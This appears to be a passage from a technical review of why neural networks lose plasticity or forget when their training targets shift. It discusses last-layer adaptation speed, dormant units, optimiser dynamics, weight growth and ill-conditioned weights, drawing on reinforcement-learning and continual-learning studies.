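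### How quickly can the last layer adapt?

Even when a last layer that fits the new target exists, gradient descent may take a long time to find it. Hold the features fixed and train only W, using half the squared error averaged over the N examples. Let W* be the best last layer for the new target, and let C = ΦᵀΦ/N, the matrix of average products between features. The gradient is C(W − W*), so one step changes the error in the weights by

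W − W* ← (I − αC)(W − W*)

The eigenvectors of C are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the average squared size of the features along its direction. Each step multiplies the error along that direction by 1 − αλᵢ. With α = 1 and λ = 0.01, about 37% of the error remains after 100 steps. With λ = 0.5, less than 1% remains after seven steps.

These are roughly the eigenvalues in the second version of the four-image example, 0.5 for the two large features and 0.0098 for the two small ones. Renaming A and B changes only the weights on the large features, so the last layer adapts in a few steps. Changing the labels to A, B, A, B requires large weights on the small features, and more than a third of the error remains after 100 steps. A larger step size helps only up to a point, because the error grows along any direction where αλ exceeds 2. The largest eigenvalue thus limits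 the step size, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest determines how much more slowly the error shrinks along the slowest direction than along the fastest. Features with a high ratio are called ill-conditioned.

The last layer also learns more slowly when there are more classes, even if the features are fully collapsed. If the class means have length 1 after subtracting their overall average, K classes give K − 1 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 1/(K − 1). With α = 1, 100 steps leave almost no error for 10 classes, 11% for 47 classes and 36% for 100. This supports the suspicion that a slow last layer contributes to the trouble on EMNIST and mini-ImageNet. Raising the last layer's step size in proportion to K − 1 would cancel the effect, but the last layer would then need a different step size from the layers below.

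If the target never stops moving, a slow direction never catches up. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, analyse this case for a linear last layer that predicts values in reinforcement learning. Let e be the gap between the current weights and the best weights at that moment, Σ the equivalent of C, and b the average product of features and targets. In continuous time, and with Σ held constant,

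d‖e‖²/dt = −4 eᵀΣe − 2 eᵀΣ⁻¹(db/dt)

The first term always shrinks the gap, but most weakly along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. The second term comes from the movement of the target and can widen the gap. Because it contains Σ⁻¹, it can be largest in the directions where the first term is weakest. So when the target drifts at a constant speed v along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the output settles v/(2λ) behind it. With v = 0.01, the lag is 0.01 for λ = 0.5 and 0.5 for λ = 0.01.

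Saheb Pasand and colleagues conclude that features should be isotropic, with equal variance in every direction. In a linear regression problem with a moving solution, unequal variances slowed the tracking. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with repeatedly shuffled labels, using a penalty that pushes its features towards isotropy. It recovered faster after each shuffle than a network without the penalty. The penalty also reduced the number of inactive units, so the faster recovery cannot be attributed to the last layer's speed alone.

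*Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning* (2026) disputes the general recommendation, arguing that enforcing isotropy does not in itself make representations more robust or stable. The theorem describes how fast a last layer tracks a target on given features, so it doesn't settle this dispute. A last layer can refit quickly on isotropic features even if they contain little that the new target needs.

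### Values that change as an agent improves

In reinforcement learning, the correct values change when an agent improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the new values are rarely a simple transformation of the old ones. If all rewards doubled, all values would double and the last layer could follow. But suppose a program that plays a board game loses from two positions and correctly values both at 0. It then learns to win from one of them, so the values should be 1 and 0. If the layers below give both positions the same feature vector, as the old values allowed, no change to the last layer can give them different values.

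Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, argue that features should therefore fit the whole sequence of value functions that an agent passes through on its way to the best one. They call this sequence the value-improvement path. If a last layer on fixed features can approximate every value function on the path to within an error ε, the agent's eventual shortfall from the optimal values is at most

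2γε/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. The bound is loose, since for γ = 0.99 it is 19,800 times ε. Training on current values alone provides no such guarantee. A network can fit them perfectly by using the value of each action as a feature, and those features may be of little use for the next policy.

To test this, Dabney and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each and saved the network every 2 million frames. They then measured how well a linear layer on each saved network's features could fit the value functions of the 15 networks saved before it and the 15 saved after. The baseline agent, Double DQN, trained only on its current values, while the others had extra outputs that shaped the features. Agents that also predicted the values of their past policies fitted future value functions best and had the highest scores. The best version had about twice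 the baseline's mean and median scores.

Across the agents, the error on future value functions predicted long-term performance well but imperfectly. This suggests that features which span the path matter, though the evidence comes from only five kinds of agent with three runs of each. The test used the best linear fit after training had ended, so it does not show how quickly a last layer would adapt during training.

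### Which layers should adapt to which change?

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested the last layer's role more directly. They took trained networks, changed the problem, and retrained either all layers or only one block of layers on a small number of labelled examples.

In one test, Lee and colleagues relabeled CIFAR-10 so that class y became class 9 − y. The network scored 0% without retraining, 85.9% after retraining all layers, and 93.8% after retraining only the best single block. The last layer was the best choice for changes to the outputs. The gap of about eight points supports the forgetting account, because the network did worse when training could alter features it did not need to change. Lee and colleagues expect the advantage of freezing layers to disappear when there is plenty of new data.

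The experiment was also easier for the last layer than a stream would be. The labels changed once, and the network could train on the same examples for up to 15 passes. Lee and colleagues also tried step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1 for the last layer, 100 times those they tried for the other layers. The result therefore shows that a last layer can follow renamed classes if its step size is large enough. Gradient descent also doesn't automatically pick the right layer. A rule that froze layers with noisy gradients reached only 17.3% on the renamed classes.

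When the inputs change, adapting the first layers works better than adapting the last. Lee and colleagues prove this for a two-layer network f(x) = vᵀ ReLU(Bx), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If an invertible matrix A transforms every input, for example by permuting it, while the targets stay the same, changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ undoes the transformation exactly. Changing the last layer cannot always do this. If A flips the sign of every input and all the hidden units were positive before, they all become zero, so the network outputs zero whatever the last layer's weights are. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, retraining only the first block gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for retraining all layers.

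Lee and colleagues also added noise to one part of a trained CIFAR-10 network, then retrained different parts. The experiment shows how much the last layer can compensate for changes in the features below it.

| Where they added noise | Accuracy after retraining the last layer only | After retraining the damaged part only | After retraining all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 33.7% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
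| Second block | 34.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Third block | 62.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.3% |

Refitting the last layer could repair almost none of the damage to the early blocks and only part of the damage to the third block. If training on one target disturbs the early features, refitting the last layer to the next target will not be enough, even when only the class labels have changed.

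In one study of medical scans, the last layer alone could not adapt at all. Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, trained a network to outline structures of the uterus in MRI scans, then moved it to outlining tumours in PET/CT scans, so both the inputs and the targets changed. They used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. Training only a new last layer gave a Dice score of 0.000 on the tumours. Retraining the whole network gave 0.866 but lowered its score on the MRI task by 0.640.

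With only the deepest blocks and the last layer retrained, the network scored 0.606 on the tumours, and its score on the MRI task fell by just 0.018. The features in those blocks evidently had to change before the network could find tumours. But the zero for retraining the last layer alone doesn't show that the layer learned nothing, because a last layer that has learned a little and still labels every point as background also scores zero.

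## Do networks lose the ability to learn when only the targets change?

A network that has forgotten everything useful should still learn the next target about as fast as a fresh network, which has no useful features either. If it learns more slowly, its earlier training has harmed it in some other way. A last layer that still encodes the previous target can also slow a trained network down, because the network has to unlearn its old answers first. But this delay should be about the same after every change, so a widening gap with a fresh network points to loss of plasticity.

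To show that shifting targets reduce a network's ability to learn, an experiment should keep the inputs the same, use targets that are equally hard on average, and compare the network with a newly initialized one. Few experiments do all three.

### Thirty targets for the same images

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, came close to testing the effect of changing only the targets. They gave each of 1,000 MNIST images a target number, computed by a small network with random weights, and trained a second network to predict these numbers for a fixed number of steps. Then they drew a new random network, recomputed the targets for the same images and continued training from the second network's current weights. They repeated this until the second network had trained on 30 sets of targets.

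They call the ability to fit a new target within a fixed training budget target-fitting capacity, and measure it by the error that remains:

C = E_f E_x[(g_θ′(x) − f(x))²]

Here f is a randomly drawn target function, g is the network, and θ′ is its weights after the fixed number of steps on f. A lower C is better, despite the name. The measure does not distinguish a network that can never fit the target from one that would fit it with more steps.

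In small networks, the error grew over successive rounds. Lyle and colleagues did not train a fresh network for every round, but the first round provides the same comparison. The network was fresh then, and because they drew all the targets in the same way, the first set is as hard as the thirtieth on average. The growing error is therefore a loss of plasticity that occurred when only the targets changed.

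Network size made a large difference. Networks with about a million weights, trained on the 1,000 images, did better on later targets than on earlier ones. A network of that size can have 1,000 linearly independent features, enough for the last layer alone to fit any target on these images.

Lyle and colleagues tried two other kinds of target. For one, they multiplied the random network's output by 1,000 and took the sine, which leaves no pattern to learn, so the trained network has to memorise the target for each image. For the other, the target was 1 if the digit in the image was smaller than a threshold and 0 if not, and the threshold went up by one each round. Error again rose over time in the smaller networks, and extra width or depth slowed the rise.

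The threshold targets matter for the dispute because they depend only on the digit, so a network with one feature per digit could fit every threshold by changing only its last layer. But error in the first round is a poor estimate of how a fresh network would do on later targets. Every target is 0 in the first round, the network only has to pick out the zeros in the next, and a few rounds later it has to divide the digits into two equal groups. Some of the growing error may therefore come from harder targets. Training also doesn't push the network to learn a separate feature for each digit until the thresholds require it.

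Lyle and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning has the same effect by training three kinds of agent on five Atari games and saving their networks every million frames, up to 50 million. They then trained each saved network to match randomly generated targets. In most games, later networks were modestly worse at this than earlier ones. The inputs came from each agent's stored experience, so they also differed between saved networks.

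They also designed a penalty to prevent the loss, called initial feature regularisation (InFeR). It adds a few extra linear outputs gᵢ to the network and pulls them towards scaled-up copies of the values they had before training:

penalty = E_x Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

where θ₀ is the initial weights and β the scale, 100 in the main Atari runs. On the changing MNIST targets, the penalty removed most of the growth in error. On Atari, it helped most in games where the agent had been far below human level.

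Lyle and colleagues ran a control experiment to test which layers the InFeR penalty helps. If InFeR worked by preserving random features for the last layer to use, then adding an untrained network's outputs to an ordinary agent's features should help just as much. Adding them made no difference to the scores, and the researchers conclude that the penalty works by changing how the earlier layers learn. This is evidence against the idea that the last layer merely needs more features to choose from. It is weaker evidence about whether the last layer could adapt if it had good features, since an untrained network's features are a poor substitute for those an agent has learned and lost.

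### The successive policies of one agent

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, used targets that an agent could encounter in practice. They trained an agent on the Atari driving game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they sampled states that the policy visits and estimated the value of each state from the rewards that followed. These targets do not use bootstrapping, so they stay fixed within a task.

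They then trained a network to predict each policy's values in turn, with 1,000 iterations per policy. One version kept its weights from policy to policy, and the other started each policy from fresh random weights. The fresh network could fit every task, while the network that kept its weights took longer and longer to reduce its training error.

An agent that scores more has larger values to predict, which raises the squared error for any network. Larger values don't easily explain the gap here, though, because the fresh network had to predict the same ones. The tasks were also related, since all the policies came from one agent playing one game, so practice on earlier policies would usually be expected to help. Dabney and colleagues had found that features trained on current values can be a poor basis for predicting later ones, but they refitted only a linear layer. In this experiment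 every layer could adapt, and the network still did worse than the fresh one.

However, the inputs changed along with the targets, as Nikishin and colleagues say, because each policy visits its own states. A stricter version would fix one set of states and estimate their values under each policy. They also present the experiment, which uses one game, only as an illustration before introducing plasticity injection, a method for diagnosing loss of plasticity in a running agent.

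### Tasks with new images and new classes

The most extensive demonstrations of loss of plasticity come from Dohare and colleagues. Their largest test, Continual ImageNet, is a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each of which asks a network to tell apart a new pair of photograph classes, such as cats and houses. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that for each task the network passed 250 times over 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 new ones. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network.

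They drew the pairs at random, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. They also reset the last layer's weights to zero at the start of each task. They call this less than ideal because it tells the learner when the task changes, but it rules out a stale last layer as the cause, so the damage must have been in the layers below. Forgetting can't explain the decline either, since a network that had forgotten everything should have done about as well as it did at the start.

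A test on MNIST required less computation, which made it possible to vary the conditions. Each of 800 tasks shuffled the pixels in a new way and showed the network each of the 60,000 images once. Online accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. The fall appeared at every step size reported, in networks with between 100 and 10,000 units per layer, and whether the shuffle changed every 10,000 examples or every million. The smallest networks lost the most accuracy.

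Neither experiment changed the targets while keeping the inputs fixed. Continual ImageNet replaces both the images and the classes, and the shuffled-digit experiment changes how the digits look but keeps their labels. The experiments show that ordinary training can make a network worse at learning than it was when new, but not that this happens when familiar images get new labels. Elsayed and Mahmood could accept these results and still hold that forgetting is the main problem when classes swap labels.

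One of the robot experiments by Dohare and colleagues is closer to the case of shifting targets. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a floor whose friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million, the robot failed in every episode. The environment stayed the same, but the robot's behaviour changed, and with it the data and the targets. But a robot that walks badly also collects bad data, so the collapse does not show how much harm the changing targets did.

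Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds regular resets of a few hidden units to ordinary training. The algorithm scores each hidden unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. At each step it resets a tiny fraction of the units, those with the lowest scores. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the reset does not disturb the network's predictions. Networks trained this way kept their accuracy on Continual ImageNet and no longer lost plasticity as CIFAR-100 classes were added. Penalising large weights also worked well on Continual ImageNet, where accuracy kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

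Continual backpropagation resets units that contribute little, which should restore plasticity, but it also leaves the useful units in place. Resetting the whole network at every change would restore plasticity but erase the learned features. The success of selective resets therefore does not clearly distinguish the two explanations, because it is compatible with a network that needs both plasticity and its learned features.

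### What happens when the change is gradual?

Most of these experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next. Liu and Mou tested how much the abruptness matters, mainly by using random relabelling. They trained a four-layer network with 256 units per layer on 5,120 MNIST images, drawing new random labels after every 240 passes over the images. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within about 50 tasks. The images stayed the same and the same random process generated the labels for every task, so this is a clear case of loss of plasticity under shifting targets.

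They then replaced each switch with a series of small changes. Let y be an image's old label, written as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, let y′ be its new label, and let u give every class equal probability. At stage α of the transition, the target is

(1 − 2α)y + 2αu, for α up to ½

(2α − 1)y′ + (2 − 2α)u, for α from ½ to 1

With ten classes and α = 0.25, an image whose old label was 3 has a target of 55% for class 3 and 5% for each of the other classes. By α = 0.5 the target no longer gives the old label any extra probability, and after that the new label's probability increases.

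The network kept its ability to learn better when the targets changed in smaller steps. With an abrupt switch, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks. Steps of 0.5, which insert a single stage with uniform targets, reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With steps of 0.02, accuracy stayed close to perfect, though Liu and Mou mention a minor loss after task 35.

They found the same general pattern in larger image networks and in text. An 18-layer network memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. For text, they trained one block of T5-small, a pretrained language model, on a new cipher in each task. After 50 abrupt changes, its score on unseen text had fallen to 20%. Gradually shifting the mix of training examples from the old cipher to the new one largely prevented this drop.

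The type of network mattered too. With a penalty on large weights, the 18-layer network kept near-perfect training accuracy on both image datasets even when labels changed abruptly. The same penalty did not help the smaller network on MNIST. So a simple, standard remedy is sometimes enough to preserve a network's ability to learn after random relabelling.

Liu and Mou argue that an abrupt change leaves the weights stuck in a bad region, while a gradual one lets them follow a good solution as it moves. They prove that gradient descent can follow the solution if each new loss is the old loss with its weights passed through a linear map close to the identity. Under that assumption, a solution as good as the last one always lies nearby. It is unclear whether a new set of random labels has such a solution nearby, so the proof supports the intuition but doesn't explain the experiments.

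The benefit on images may also have a simpler cause. The transition passes through uniform targets, which train the network to give up its old answers before it sees new ones. That would clear the old answers from the last layer, and it might undo some damage in other layers. This cannot be the only reason, because gradual change also helped in the text experiments, which had no such stage. Blending old labels directly into new ones on the same images would show how much the uniform stage contributes.

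In the Up n Down experiment, the targets jump from one policy to another that has trained for 10 million more frames, whereas a learning agent's targets change gradually. The agent may therefore lose less plasticity than the experiment suggests.

### Do random labels pose the same problem as renamed classes?

Proponents of the forgetting account can reasonably object to the evidence from random labels. Random relabelling breaks up the old groups of images, so a network may have to rebuild its features after every change. If so, its difficulties are weak evidence about label permutation, where the old features would still work. The two sides may be measuring different problems.

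Some of the evidence supports this. When Liu and Mou shuffled the pixels of EMNIST images but left the labels alone, the same kind of four-layer network lost only about 10% in test accuracy over 100 tasks. They suggest the network could reuse features it had learned. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* compares methods on 200 rounds of random labels for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 rounds of shuffled class names for CIFAR-100. The gaps between methods were narrower for the shuffled names, which the paper attributes to accuracy levelling off near its limit. But it used fully connected networks for the random labels and convolutional ones for the shuffled names, so the two tests differ in architecture as well as in the kind of change.

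The objection that random labels provide no reusable features explains why a network would fail to improve under random relabelling, but not why it would get worse. A fresh network has no reusable features either, and the fiftieth set of random labels is no harder than the first. The objection therefore doesn't explain the rising error on Lyle and colleagues' changing targets or the collapse on randomly labelled MNIST.

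Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, trained a vision transformer, a more modern kind of image network, on a sequence of random labellings of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy averaged 60.4% over all tasks but 47.2% over the last tenth. The network first became better at memorising new labels and then much worse. The averages they give for other stretches imply about 58% in the first quarter of the sequence, 76% in the second, 59% in the third and 49% in the last.

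The reply is more convincing as an objection to the size of these losses. Neural collapse is harmless when classes only swap labels, but it makes new random labels harder to fit. A fall to chance accuracy under random relabelling is therefore a poor guide to how much plasticity a network would lose under label permutation.

Networks can also lose plasticity when the targets are more structured than random labels. In Up n Down, the values of successive policies are related to one another, and the network still fell behind a fresh one, although its inputs changed as well. Elsayed and Mahmood's label-permuted EMNIST stream changes only the labels, and images that shared a label before a permutation still share one afterward. Most of their methods lost plasticity on it.

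The most direct comparison of the two kinds of change again comes from Razavi Rohani and colleagues, who tested both random relabelling and shuffled class names on CIFAR-10, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. For each method, they trained the network on a new task for a fifth of the usual time, then subtracted the accuracy of a re-initialised network trained for the same time from the network's accuracy. A positive difference means that earlier training helped.

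| Method | How it works | Gain over a fresh network, random labels (points) | Gain over a fresh network, shuffled class names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Resets little-used units | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| ReDo | Resets inactive units | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| CReLU | Gives each unit two outputs with opposite signs | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| L2 Init with EWC | Pulls weights towards their initial values and protects those that mattered for earlier tasks | 1.8 | 4.5 |
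| NeuMoSync | Uses a small controller network to adjust every unit | 8.1 | 12.4 |

All the gains are positive, so none of these methods left the network worse off than a fresh one. Earlier training helped a little even with random labels. Four of the five methods gained more when only the class names changed, as one would expect if the networks were reusing features.

Continual backpropagation is the exception. It reached 90.1% accuracy on the shuffled classes with the full training time, so it had kept its ability to learn. But early in each task it did no better than a fresh network, even though the features it needed for the previous task would have suited the new one. Either it had lost those features or its last layer was slow to use them. A network can therefore keep its plasticity and still get almost no benefit from what it learned before, which is the failure that the forgetting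 account describes.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old weights, but Razavi Rohani and colleagues found that networks trained with it alone lost a good deal of plasticity, so they combined it with a pull towards the initial weights. In Elsayed and Mahmood's streams, however, networks trained with a version of EWC kept improving under label permutation. Those networks saw each example only once, whereas experiments with random labels usually repeat the images until the network has memorised them. How completely a network fits each set of targets before they change may matter as much as whether examples that shared a label still share one afterwards.

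## What inside a network makes new targets harder to fit?

When a network has to change its features to fit a new target, every layer below the last learns from a gradient that backpropagation carries down from the output. Researchers have proposed several ways that earlier training can weaken this gradient or lead to update steps of the wrong size.

A hidden layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W. The entries of the result, z = Wa, are the pre-activations, one for each unit. The layer then applies an activation function σ to each of them, most often ReLU. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and let δ⁺ and W⁺ belong to the next layer up. Then

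δ = σ′(z) ⊙ (W⁺ᵀ δ⁺)

gradient for W = δ aᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient for W is small if the slopes σ′(z) are near zero, if the weights above shrink the signal, or if the input a is small.

Weak gradients below the last layer do harm only if the features have to change. If the features already suit the new target, a network whose lower layers barely learn may even do better, as networks with frozen layers did on renamed classes in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A useful question about each mechanism is therefore whether it would still hurt a network with good features.

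### Dormant units

A ReLU unit whose pre-activation is negative on every input has an output and a slope of zero. Its incoming weights get no gradient because the slope is zero, and its outgoing weights get none because the output is zero. The unit keeps outputting zero unless changes in earlier layers make its pre-activation positive on some input.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by dividing the average size of its output by the average for its layer. They call a unit dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, so a threshold of zero counts only units that always output zero. In agents learning Atari games, the share of dormant units grew steadily during training.

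"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports that when networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, the number of dormant (nearly inactive) units fell over time. When the labels were shuffled during training, the number rose and jumped at each shuffle. The paper also reports results for agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, so that the inputs no longer depended on how the agent played. Dormant units still accumulated with the usual bootstrapped targets, but their number fell with fixed random targets. Moving targets therefore seem to matter more here than moving inputs.

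Units that went dormant mostly stayed dormant, and deleting them during training did not change the agents' scores. Doubling or quadrupling the network's width left the percentage of dormant units about the same. Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, periodically checks every layer and resets dormant units in the same way as continual backpropagation. It improved scores, most clearly when the agent took many gradient steps for each step in the game, the setting that also produced the most dormant units. Resetting random units instead, or the most active ones, caused performance to collapse.

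The deletion result suggests that dormant units would do little harm to a network with good features, since the remaining units carry everything the network currently uses. Dormant units should matter when a target needs something new. Sokar and colleagues trained an agent's network that had many dormant units to imitate a better agent. The network got worse as training went on, while a fresh network kept improving. But the two networks differed in more than their dormant units, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap those units caused.

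### The first steps after the targets change

Much of the damage happens in the first few hundred steps after a switch. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST images, then reshuffled the labels and kept training. At first the network is confidently wrong, so the loss pushes down the scores of the old classes before it builds up the new ones. Shrinking either the last-layer weights or the features would lower those scores, and in practice mostly the features shrank. In many units, the gradient pushed the pre-activation down for every input. The number of dead units rose sharply in this phase and later fell only part of the way back.

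The optimiser makes this worse. Adam divides a running average m of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average v of the squared gradient:

step = α m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The standard settings average m over roughly the last 10 steps and v over roughly the last 1,000. Once a network has memorised its labels, its gradients are tiny. Suppose the gradient for one weight then jumps from 0.001 to 1 and stays there. Because m catches up much faster than v, the steps grow to about 6.6 times their normal size after a dozen updates. In their 2023 paper on plasticity, Lyle and colleagues found that this made Adam diverge on re-randomised MNIST labels and silenced most of the ReLU units. A larger ε and a shorter memory for v prevented it. In the later experiment, resetting Adam's averages at the switch roughly halved the number of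 dead units.

A ReLU unit can also lose its nonlinearity without dying. If its pre-activation is positive on every input, its slope is always one, so it passes gradients unchanged but computes only a linear function. If every unit did this, the whole network would be linear, however many layers it had. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie units" and found that they also become more common right after a switch. Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, prevents units from dying but doesn't stop them from becoming linear in this way. Networks that used it still lost plasticity on random labels, though less abruptly.

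The size of each change in targets matters, as it did in Liu and Mou's experiments with gradual change. Lyle and colleagues re-randomised between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, keeping the total amount of relabelling equal. Changing 1% at a time barely hurt performance, but changing 10% at a time made it decline much faster.

### Why does each switch push units down again?

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, trace the downward push on preactivations to the last layer. Suppose a hidden unit responds to cats, which have label 3, and its last-layer weights are 1 for label 3 and −0.1 for label 7. The label for cats then changes to 7. The network still predicts label 3 with near certainty, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output is about 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1, and the next step lowers the unit's response to cats. This happens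 because the last layer still encodes the old label, even though the unit detects cats as well as before.

For random new labels, Nakatsuka and Kubo derive that the average push on a unit's mean pre-activation is proportional to

κ Σₙ qₙ σ′(zₙ) σ(zₙ)

The sum runs over the examples, and a positive total means the unit's mean is pushed down. κ measures how closely the last layer is aligned with the features for the old labels. It is positive whenever the network has learned its old task better than chance, provided the classes are equally common. qₙ measures how much a step on example n moves the unit's mean. One part of it comes from the average input to the layer, and the other comes from the unit's bias, the constant added to its pre-activation. For ReLU, σ′(z)σ(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so if every qₙ is positive, no example pushes the mean back up. Each new task rebuilds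 the alignment, so the next switch pushes the mean down again.

To test this, they blocked the routes by which the push reaches the mean. They trained a fully connected network on random labels for CIFAR-10 images. When they subtracted the average from the images alone, the network's online accuracy fell to 11%, close to chance, within 50 tasks. When they also subtracted the averages of the hidden layers' outputs, accuracy stayed near 99% for the first 50 tasks but fell to 63% by tasks 181 to 200. It stayed at 99% only when they also held the biases near zero.

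In their clearest test, they kept a network's outputs exactly the same at the start of a task and replaced only the slopes that backpropagation uses, taking them from an earlier or later point in the same training run. In three settings, restoring the early slopes raised online accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, and giving the early network the degraded slopes lowered it by 6 to 68 points. Lost slopes therefore cause slow learning rather than merely accompanying it.

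In a convolutional network, the last hidden layer declined after each task switch but recovered within the task, while the layers below it kept declining. The share of dead units was a poor guide to how much plasticity the network had lost. On Continual ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.001, 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead by task 500, and the network scored 28 points lower than a newly initialized one. With a learning rate of 0.0001, 49% were dead, but the network had lost no plasticity.

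This mechanism could harm even a network with good features, because the old last layer causes the push. Label permutation should therefore trigger it, as in the cat example, although Nakatsuka and Kubo did not test that case. Their evidence for the role of the last layer is also weaker than their evidence for the slopes. Removing the part of the output error that all classes of examples share helped only at the first switch in one setting, and it made performance 21 points worse on Continual ImageNet. Dohare and colleagues set the last layer to zero before every Continual ImageNet task and still saw accuracy fall, so an outdated last layer can't be the only cause. Blocking the routes also left about a fifth of the loss on shuffled MNIST pixels, and the routes explained little of the loss in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activations over a batch of examples.

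### Growing weights and shrinking steps

Weights tend to grow during training, and the effect depends on whether the network uses layer normalisation. This operation takes a layer's pre-activations for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the weights below it by a constant c then leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradient by c. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, define an effective learning rate that takes this into account:

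α/‖W‖² for plain gradient steps

α/‖W‖ for steps that divide out the size of the gradient, as Adam's roughly do

If the weights grow tenfold, a plain gradient descent step has a hundredth of its former effect and an Adam step about a tenth, because a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one.

Lyle and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 500 successive random labellings of CIFAR-10. Without layer normalisation, the gradients of the network's outputs grew until training became unstable, while with layer normalisation they shrank. Both networks got worse as their weights grew. Rescaling the normalised network's weights to their original size after every task kept its performance at the level of a fresh network. This is an unusually clean intervention because it changes the effective step size but not the network's outputs. Lyle and colleagues turned it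 into a general method, Normalize-and-Project (NaP), which puts layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly rescales the weights.

Layer normalisation can also help dead units recover. A dead unit's pre-activation still contributes to the mean and standard deviation of its layer, and so affects the other units. A small gradient therefore reaches its weights. Because Adam compensates for small gradients, it can turn this one into a step large enough to revive the unit.

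The shrinking steps affect every layer whose output goes through normalisation. The last layer usually has none after it, so its steps keep their effect. This might help a network with good features, because the features would change slowly while the last layer followed the new target. Lyle and colleagues found that even some agents that learn a single game need the decline, because parts of the value function are only learnable once the effective learning rate is small enough. This helps explain why weight decay often hurts such agents. The decline becomes a problem when a later target needs new features and the steps have become too small to build them.

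### Unequal singular values

Kastner and colleagues locate a different problem in the shape of the weight matrices. Any weight matrix can be written as

W = U S Vᵀ

where the columns uᵢ of U and vᵢ of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values sᵢ. The layer turns an input along vᵢ into an output along uᵢ and stretches it by sᵢ. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is the condition number.

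Let g be the gradient at the layer's output. Backpropagation passes down

Wᵀg = V S Uᵀg = Σᵢ sᵢ (uᵢᵀg) vᵢ

so it multiplies the part of the gradient along uᵢ by sᵢ. Take a layer with singular values 2 and 0.02, and suppose that g has a component of 0.6 along the first direction and 0.8 along the second. The layer passes down 1.2 and 0.016. Most of the error lay along the second direction, and the layers below receive almost nothing about it. If two such layers follow each other with their directions aligned, they multiply the weak part by 0.0004 and the strong part by 4.

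With a fixed target this does little harm, because later gradients tend to lie along directions the weights already emphasise. A new target may need other directions, where the weights weaken the gradient signal passed back and so slow learning in the layers below. The layer's own weights W aren't slowed in this way, because their gradient, gaᵀ, doesn't contain W's singular values. Their progress depends instead on the input a, which the layers below may also have shrunk in some directions.

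Kastner and colleagues prove how long this can delay learning in a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, trained with the cross-entropy loss. They hold the overall size of each matrix, the root of the sum of its squared entries, at 1, as layer normalisation in effect does. Let P project onto the hidden directions that the new task needs, and let

M = ‖PW₁‖² + ‖W₂P‖²

measure how much weight the network has there. Suppose that solving the task requires M to reach at least m. The difference between the predicted and correct probabilities never has length above √2. With A = √2 E‖x‖, where E‖x‖ is the average length of the inputs, the gradient for PW₁ is therefore at most A‖W₂P‖, and the gradient for W₂P at most A‖PW₁‖. Each matrix can only grow in these directions as fast as the other one allows. It follows that

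dM/dt ≤ 4AM, so M(t) ≤ M(0)e^(4At)

and the time T to solve the task satisfies

T ≥ (1/4A) ln(m/M(0))

If the task needs only the direction in which both matrices have their smallest singular values, M(0) is the sum of the squares of those two values. In terms of the condition numbers κ₁ and κ₂ of the matrices, the bound becomes, up to constants,

T ≳ log(m · min(κ₁, κ₂))

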